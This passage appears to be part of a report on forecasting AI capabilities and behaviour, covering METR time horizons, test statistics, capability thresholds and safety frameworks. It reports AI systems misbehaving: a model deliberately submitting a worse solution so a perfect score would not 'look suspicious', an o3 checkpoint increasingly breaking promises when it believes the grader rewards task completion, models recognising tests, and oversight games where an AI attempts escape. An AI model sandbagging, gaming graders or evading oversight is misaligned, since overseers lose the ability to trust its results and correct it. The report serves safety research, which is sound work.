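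GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 could work, and AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and predicted that the tenfold pace would slow in 2026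 or 2027. METR's November figure showed no sign of this slowdown.

If tenfold growth continues, the best models will reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. At threefold growth, they would reach 81 hours, or about two working weeks. A developer choosing safeguards for a 2027 model would have to plan for both.

The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

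The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for an AI system, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can hide changes in how fast models are improving.

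Measuring the best models is also getting harder. METR considered its previous tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. As models near the limit of what a set of tasks can measure, small decisions in the analysis matter more, and correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). Longer tasks would help, but they may take a skilled person days, so testing them on people is slow and expensive.

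METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, unlike most jobs. The November report added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

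Companies have also begun to publish figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers jobs that its researchers gave to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

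*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. It estimates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take testers who are new to them, and those testers take longer than a researcher who already knows the project. Naam also had to infer the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability. Even so, a forecaster would be badly wrong to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon could do 27-hour jobs in an office.

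For some dangerous abilities, though, such a large discount would be a mistake. Someone breaking into a computer has a clear goal and knows at once whether an attempt has worked. In this respect, hacking is more like METR's tasks than like running a research project, so a model's disappointing results in ordinary work are weak evidence that it can't hack.

### What the computing budget leaves out

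Forecasts from pretraining alone also miss what developers and users add afterwards. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply what it knows. OpenAI now publishes its models' loss in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), but loss measures only how well a model predicts text.

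Post-training can teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without written reasoning, on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This task length, called the time horizon, has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's time horizon, which is measured with written reasoning and tools, has been doubling every few months. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but much of the recent progress seems to depend on how models use what they learned in pretraining.

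Reinforcement learning also makes progress uneven. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have focused their training. Someone who knows only the planned size of a network and its dataset can't tell which abilities the developer will train hardest.

One approach is to forecast the best score a model could reach after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a large collection of models to do this and finds that the best attainable score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of pretraining compute. For judging safety, this score is more useful than an average, because someone who stole the model's parameters could train it further. But the curve reflects the post-training methods used on those models, and a better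 method could later raise it.

Tools add further uncertainty. An agent that can run its own code, read the error message and try again has many chances to get the code right, while a model without tools has one. Before METR tests a model, its staff try the model with different supporting software and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Other people will keep improving this kind of software after the model's release, so the model's abilities can grow while its parameters stay the same.

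Running a model many times has a similar effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is usually easy in hacking. But real attempts are not fully independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts at those would probably have helped little.

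Many agents working together can also divide up a job. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 agents could solve one each. This makes sense for measuring a single agent, but a team can finish a large project made of short pieces even if the horizon does not rise. Forecasters would need to know how many copies people will run and how well the copies will cooperate. The number of copies depends on the price of the computing power needed to run the model, rather than on how much the developer spent to train it. More than 1,000 agents worked together in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, and nobody could have predicted from a forecast of a single model's loss what such a group would manage.

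AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which can change the trend. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). At OpenAI, agents write more code and run more experiments, but in September 2026 the company expected overall progress to rise more slowly than those measures. If either company is speeding up, a forecast based on its earlier models will be too low.

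### The record of forecasters

Some forecasters extend trends over time instead of starting from a model's computing budget. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods against past results for 38 models. They then used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons by users, and used that rating to predict its test scores. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They warned that this might be too low, but it was slightly too high. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for its Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

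Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Cybench tests hacking, an ability that is especially important to forecast accurately when assessing safety.

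Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

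The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The forecasts in Todd's article are one person's selection, and not all of them were too low. Todd's own prediction of six hours for METR's 80% horizon looked about right, and the prediction for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Epoch AI's survey also shows that some forecasters did well over a single year. But nearly all the large errors were in the same direction, so bad luck is a poor explanation for them.

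Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often predicting a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. The second was misreading low scores. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be much closer to a high score than it looks.

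In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, a developer who planned its safeguards around that forecast would have had them ready more than three years too late.

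## How far tests on present models speak for the next one

A capability forecast does not show how a planned model will tend to behave or how well its safeguards will hold. Developers usually judge both by testing their current models and expecting the next one to be similar. This works only if the tests establish something about the current model and that result also holds for a model with different parameters.

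### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers set a model 3,000 tasks in which it could delete a user's files without permission, and it never does. Let *p* be its failure rate, the long-run share of such tasks in which it would delete them. The model gets through one task cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the highest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, they set the limit where a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

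(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs put a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. A rate that high would mean 1,000 deletions in a million uses. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 0.1%.

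Ruling out rare failures takes very large tests. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes three million runs without a failure, and the one-in-a-billion standard of US aviation would take three billion. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, considers a medical model unacceptable if 0.1% of its output is harmful, so 3,000 clean runs would not be enough to approve one.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers wrote 100 tasks and reworded each one 30 times, they may have learned little more than they would have from the original 100, and the limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.1%. The tasks must also be a random sample of those the model will be given in use. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and even ordinary users can differ from testers. In a study that Reiter describes, language models handled health queries well when researchers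 gave them the patient's situation directly or had another model play the patient. The models did much worse with real people, who often gave confused explanations.

### Why the limit stops at the model tested

The failure rate applies to one set of parameters under one set of conditions. A new model has new parameters and its own failure rate, which the derivation doesn't connect to the old one. To connect them, an assessor has to add an assumption. For example, assuming that the new model will fail at most ten times as often as the old one raises the limit from 0.1% to 1%.

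That factor of ten has to come from experience with earlier models, and there isn't much of it. Suppose a developer has replaced its model five times, and no replacement behaved markedly worse than the model before it. The approximation 3/*n* is poor when *n* is this small, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), shows that the record is compatible with a chance as high as 45% that the next replacement will be markedly worse. Running another million tasks on the present model would not change this, because each replacement counts as only one trial. Even 45% is optimistic, because the formula assumes that every replacement comes from the same process, while developers keep changing the data, the training and the size of the network.

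Methods for making models safer don't always transfer to other models either. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction had improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's small open models, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but they would have been hard to foresee from the success on the first model.

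### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test of honesty may measure something else, such as general knowledge. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, describes construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for qualities like personality that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Its tasks should cover all the important aspects of that quality. Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same quality (convergent validity), and less closely with those of tests of different qualities (discriminant validity).

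Researchers can check the last two by comparing scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, for which there are many tests. If they all measure the same ability, models' scores on them should rise and fall together. Tests of a model's values are less reliable. They can give very different results depending on simple features of their design, according to Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants.

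In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked the discriminant validity of a range of safety tests. They combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve ability tests into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

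| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
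| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (81.5%).

A developer could confidently predict that its next, more capable model will score higher on ETHICS. The prediction would probably be right, but it would be little evidence of safety, because a model that can identify the moral answer may still not act on it. Sycophancy also increased with capability, so a developer going by that trend would expect the next model to flatter users more unless something in the training changed. Tests whose scores improve with capability still have some value. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, more capable systems cause fewer accidents, so some kinds of safety may come with ability. But a rising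 score on such a test cannot show that a developer's safety work is succeeding.

Researchers also can't reliably guess which tests have this problem. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Ren's team compared two common measures of calibration on the same set of questions. One had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other only 20.1%.

### Effort and recognition

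Test results also depend on the testers' effort and skill. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what more skilled testers could get it to do. It can distort a trend as well as a single result. Suppose a model scores 20% with poor tools but would have scored 40% with good ones. The testers then improve their tools, and the next model scores 50%. The score has risen by 30 points, but only 10 of those came from the model. Anyone who extends the trend to a third model will expect far too large a jump. If the testers had instead used poor tools on both models, the forecast for the third would be too low.

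A model may also recognise propensity tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean runs, only the 300 in which it did not recognise the test are evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its rate of misbehaviour, instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the runs give no limit. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise a test without writing that down.

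*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples of models reasoning about how someone will judge them. In one of the paper's own tests, the scoring program rewarded one style of code and the user wanted another. GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and wrote what the user wanted. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model had obtained the correct answers without permission. It deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so a tester who looked only at the score would have seen nothing wrong.

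### From a small test to a large release

Several groups have tried to forecast results they had not yet observed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the model the same and change only the number of queries. Because a model's answers vary, a query that it refuses once may still have, say, a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time someone sends it. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It gives testers more information than a list of refusals because it shows how close each query came to succeeding.

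Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger release will include more extreme ones. Jones's team found that these extremes grow in a regular way. With each tenfold increase in queries, the logarithm of the highest expected probability shrinks toward zero by about the same factor.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks to two-thirds of its size when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which are probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer,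 but extrapolating from its elicitation probabilities suggests that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

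The researchers did a similar experiment on propensity. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those a company might give to a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by five percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. A multiple-choice answer also may not match what a model does when it acts.

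The experiments by Jones and colleagues are good evidence that a small test can provide some information about a much larger release of the same model, but they don't cover the next model. They also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. They did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who find new uses for it.

### From a weaker opponent to a stronger one

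A safeguard that works today may fail against a more capable model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. In their experiments, one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games for every one it loses. They took the ratings from a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

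The team fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points stronger than the original overseer. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers in which each model checks one slightly stronger than itself.

Oversight succeeded an estimated 13.5% of the time in a party game where players try to identify a hidden culprit, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in a computer program, and 9.4% in a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company. The highest estimate was 51.7%, for judging a debate between two models, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates generally fell further as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI grew.

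These games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models were prompted to play a part, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a real monitor would fail. The games are more reliable evidence that a monitor's success rate depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. If a developer trains a stronger model and keeps the same monitor, the old rate no longer applies, and the developer has to measure or forecast a new one.

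### Across one training run

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, tracked reward-seeking through the training of a single model. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic procedure that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. Whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

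The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They wrote large numbers of fake articles and textbooks and trained two copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the copies' behavior differs in line with what each believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. Because the beliefs come from training rather than the task instructions, it is harder for the model to spot a test.

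They applied this to several checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
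|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Anyone who tested only the early checkpoint and assumed that the result would carry over would have underestimated the gap by a factor of almost five. An ordinary honesty test could have been worse than no test. If the model correctly guessed that the testers were grading honesty, it would have broken its promise 24% of the time early in training and 9% late. The developer would have recorded an improvement, even though the model's honesty had become much more dependent on what it expected to be graded.

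The result comes from one training run, and safety training might have changed the outcome. The fake documents also seem to have primed the early checkpoint for honesty in general, since both versions reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate. But other evidence supports the trend. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly chose what the grader preferred on harmless matters such as quotation-mark style, while its preference between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also describes a check on a different model, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had trained to cheat on its tasks. On one coding habit, the gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one.

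A developer who had measured several checkpoints could have seen the trend and extended it. Some changes during training seem regular enough for this. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters follows a nearly straight line. In experiments with eight models, researchers predicted the final change from a short early part of training and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. That finding is about ability, though, and propensities may not follow as straight a path.

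It would be better to know why a trait spreads during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Based on a simplified mathematical model, *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

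Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to be reinforced. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, such a trick has only 100 chances, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* calculates that enough variety in training can make this reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

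A developer knows before training begins how varied the training will be. If this hypothesis holds for large models, developers could forecast a propensity from the training plan, much as they use scaling laws to forecast loss. It would also give them an awkward choice, because varied training is one of the usual ways to make a model more generally useful.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that none of this will be enough for the model that matters most. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, they divide the history of AI into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Developers have to make the AI safe in the first period, and its safety has to last into the second, when they cannot test it without risking everyone's life.

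In one analogy, someone is thinking of making a colleague called Bob dictator of a country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour would prove little. Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it has a real chance to seize power, but this would only test an AI weak enough to be fooled, and the AI they are worried about would be too capable for that.

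Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they could not test, as some designers of space probes have. Those engineers had strong theories, which AI developers lack. Even a strong theory can fail outside the range where it has been tested. Newton's laws passed a great many tests, yet a mission to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed if engineers had relied on them. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

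In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, written in January 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak instead assumes that even superintelligent systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of present models. If so, researchers can develop and test safety methods on today's models and expect the lessons to apply later. Barak adds that a method that shows no sign of working now probably won't work on future systems either. He also expects AI to become general through continuous, uneven improvement rather than at a single moment.

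If Barak is right, behaviour should change fairly smoothly from one model to the next, and the errors in forecasts based on earlier models should stay about the same size. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, forecasts may be accurate for years and then fail when an AI has a real opportunity to take over. Both views are compatible with good test results today, so one more good result does little to decide between them.

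Evidence about *why* models behave well is more useful than evidence that they do. The o3 experiment supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the late checkpoint kept its promises mainly when it believed that honesty would benefit it. But researchers discovered this on an existing model, with a method they can use again on the next one, as Barak would hope. The oversight games also support both sides, because success rates fell a long way but followed a curve that researchers could fit.

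The change from before to after may also be more gradual than the story of Bob suggests. Mayors and governors fall between a mock dictator and a real one, because they hold real power that others can take back. AI agents are already in such positions. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July 2026 had a real opportunity to break the rules, and developers learned something from it that no staged test had shown them. If opportunities grow gradually, developers will get more evidence of this kind, but they still won't have tested what an AI does with power that nobody can take back.

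How much that final step matters depends on whether people could recover from a failure. Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that does not do what people intend. If he is right, a failed forecast would be terrible, but people could still learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a failure would kill everyone.

Barak's view seems the better guide to the next model of a known kind, because that model will share most of its training with its predecessor and people will probably still be able to stop it. For a system strong enough to take over, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that evidence is lacking, and Barak's assumption about scaling does not replace it. Both sides could agree that there is little reason to trust a safeguard against a strong model if it fails against a weak one, though success against the weak model would not show that it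 works against the strong one. On this reasoning, an anomaly like the o3 result should count for more than a large number of passed tests.

### Predictions made before training

Developers mostly test a model after training it. An evaluation becomes prospective when someone writes down the expected result in advance. Before training starts, the developer would register its plan for the model, the exact tests, and a probability for each possible result. An outside body would hold these predictions, then run the tests and score the predictions once the model existed.

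The Brier score is a simple way to score a yes-or-no prediction. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with "yes" counted as one and "no" as zero, so lower is better. Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance that its monitor will catch fewer than nine in ten of the new model's attempts to break the rules. The score is 0.1², or 0.01, if the monitor catches at least nine in ten, and 0.9², or 0.81, if it catches fewer. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so a developer whose average is higher than that would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

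The predictions should also have to beat a forecast that copies the last model's results. Copying will look very accurate in years when little changes. A forecasting method is useful if it can predict changes in behaviour, such as the one between the early and late checkpoints of o3.

The developer should not choose the tests alone, since it could pick easy ones or train the model on the questions to make the prediction come true. Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure for a similar reason. The outside body would also have to check that the tests measure what they are meant to, because an accurate forecast of a model's score on the ETHICS benchmark would still mostly be a forecast of its ability.

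Parts of this have already been done. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, though that forecast concerned capability. Jones and colleagues forecast bad behaviour and scored their forecasts against results they had held back, but for a model that already existed. Developers could practise on checkpoints by predicting the second half of a training run from the first. They could also use the hypothesis about varied training to predict how reward-seeking will differ between two small models, one with more varied training than the other, and then train both to check the prediction.

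A public record of such forecasts would show how large the errors usually are, which regulators need to know to set a safety buffer. Evidence would build up slowly, because predictions about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. Even if the forecasts for ten successive models were all accurate, the chance of failure on the eleventh could still be as high as 26%, according to the exact version of the rule of three at 95% confidence.

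## Capability thresholds set in advance

Capability thresholds let developers decide how to respond to a dangerous ability before they know which model will have it. A developer with a good threshold needs a test that shows when a model is approaching it and enough warning to have the safeguards ready, but doesn't need to predict exactly what its next model will do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists these thresholds first among the elements the policies share.

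### From a threat to an alarm

The agent in the earlier example, whose forecasters worried about a cyberattack that cuts the power to hospitals, can show how a developer makes a threshold. (The figures are again invented.)

The developer starts with a threat model. For example, a gang of ordinary programmers chooses a power company to attack, steals an employee's password, finds a previously unknown flaw in the software that protects the control network, writes a program to exploit it, and shuts off the power.

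The assessors then look for the bottleneck, the step that stops such gangs today. Passwords are easy to steal, but few people can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software. A model with that ability would let many more gangs carry out the attack, while one that only wrote more convincing emails would change little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

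Assessors can't let a model attack a real power company to see whether it succeeds, so they need a measurable proxy. They collect flaws in well-defended programs and record how long specialists take to exploit each one. A panel of hacking experts judges that the danger begins when a model can exploit half of the flaws that take a specialist 40 hours. Another panel might have said 20 hours or 80, because the proxy leaves out much of what a real attack involves, including defenders who might notice it.

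A developer that waited for a model to reach 40 hours would act too late. Models improve between tests, safeguards take time to install, and outsiders may get more out of a model than the testers did. The developer therefore adds a safety buffer by setting an alarm at a lower level:

alarm level = danger level / (*g*ᵗ × *e*)

Here *g* is the factor by which the length of tasks that models can handle grows each year. The exponent *t* is the time in years between tests, plus the time needed to install the safeguards. The factor *e* allows for better elicitation by outsiders. METR's time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so *g* is about 10. If the developer tests every six months, needs three months to install safeguards and sets *e* at 1.5, then *t* is 0.75 and the alarm level is 40 / (5.6 × 1.5), or about 4.7 hours, which is about an eighth of the dangerous level of 40 hours.

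The size of the buffer depends on the interval between tests and the assumed growth rate. Testing every three months would raise the alarm level to 8.4 hours, which would mean fewer false alarms but more testing. A developer who expected threefold growth would set the alarm at 11.7 hours. If growth turned out to be tenfold, a model could score just below that level at one test, and nine months later the developer's best model could be doing 66-hour tasks for its testers and 99-hour tasks for skilled outsiders.

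Finally, the developer writes down which safeguards the alarm triggers. Here they might be a filter that blocks hacking requests from the public, checks on customers who need the full ability, and better protection for the model's parameters, since a gang with its own copy could remove the filter. A developer that tests every model before release can also delay a model's release until the safeguards are ready. But it still needs the buffer, because someone could steal an unreleased model, or it could do damage inside the company.

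Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for increases in scale, but the company found this buffer hard to establish. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and its techniques could not confidently predict one. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

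The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. One round of tests had also finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush, which is sensible because a rushed test can underestimate a model. But a longer interval needs a larger buffer, since at tenfold annual growth models improve by a factor of 3.2 in six months, compared with 1.8 in three.

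### Defining the next level before reaching it

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger with the safeguards it required. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, among other things, substantially help someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement of the policy's third version, says the original policy defined these two levels in detail. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training ASL-3 models.

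In 2023 nobody could write useful safeguards for systems several generations away, but a company that waited until it had a dangerous model would be writing the rules under pressure to release it. Anthropic always defined the rules one level ahead, so it had to understand only the next step. The method relies on models not skipping a level between tests, and it suits the next model of a known kind much better than a system of unknown design.

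The method worked reasonably well at first. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse, which had four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for suspicious patterns, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters. In March 2025, Anthropic added thresholds for safeguards beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. It needed the ASL-3 safeguards two months later, in May 2025.

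Anthropic has since stopped trying to specify so much in advance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its recommendations for the industry no longer use safety levels and now ask developers for a strong argument that a model is safe. According to MarketNews, a news aggregator, the old thresholds had proved vaguer than Anthropic expected, and a company could hardly meet the requirements of the higher levels alone.

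### How three companies' frameworks compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind also has two levels. It added the lower one in April 2026 to cover significant risks that fall short of severe. Anthropic lists four thresholds.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2 |
| Areas covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
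| Timing | Report on risks every three to six months, and extra analyses for some new models | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first release, with checks on later versions | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Result of reaching a threshold | Stated safeguards, plus a published analysis of the remaining risk | Safeguards and, at the upper level, a safety case | No release until the risk is "sufficiently minimized" |

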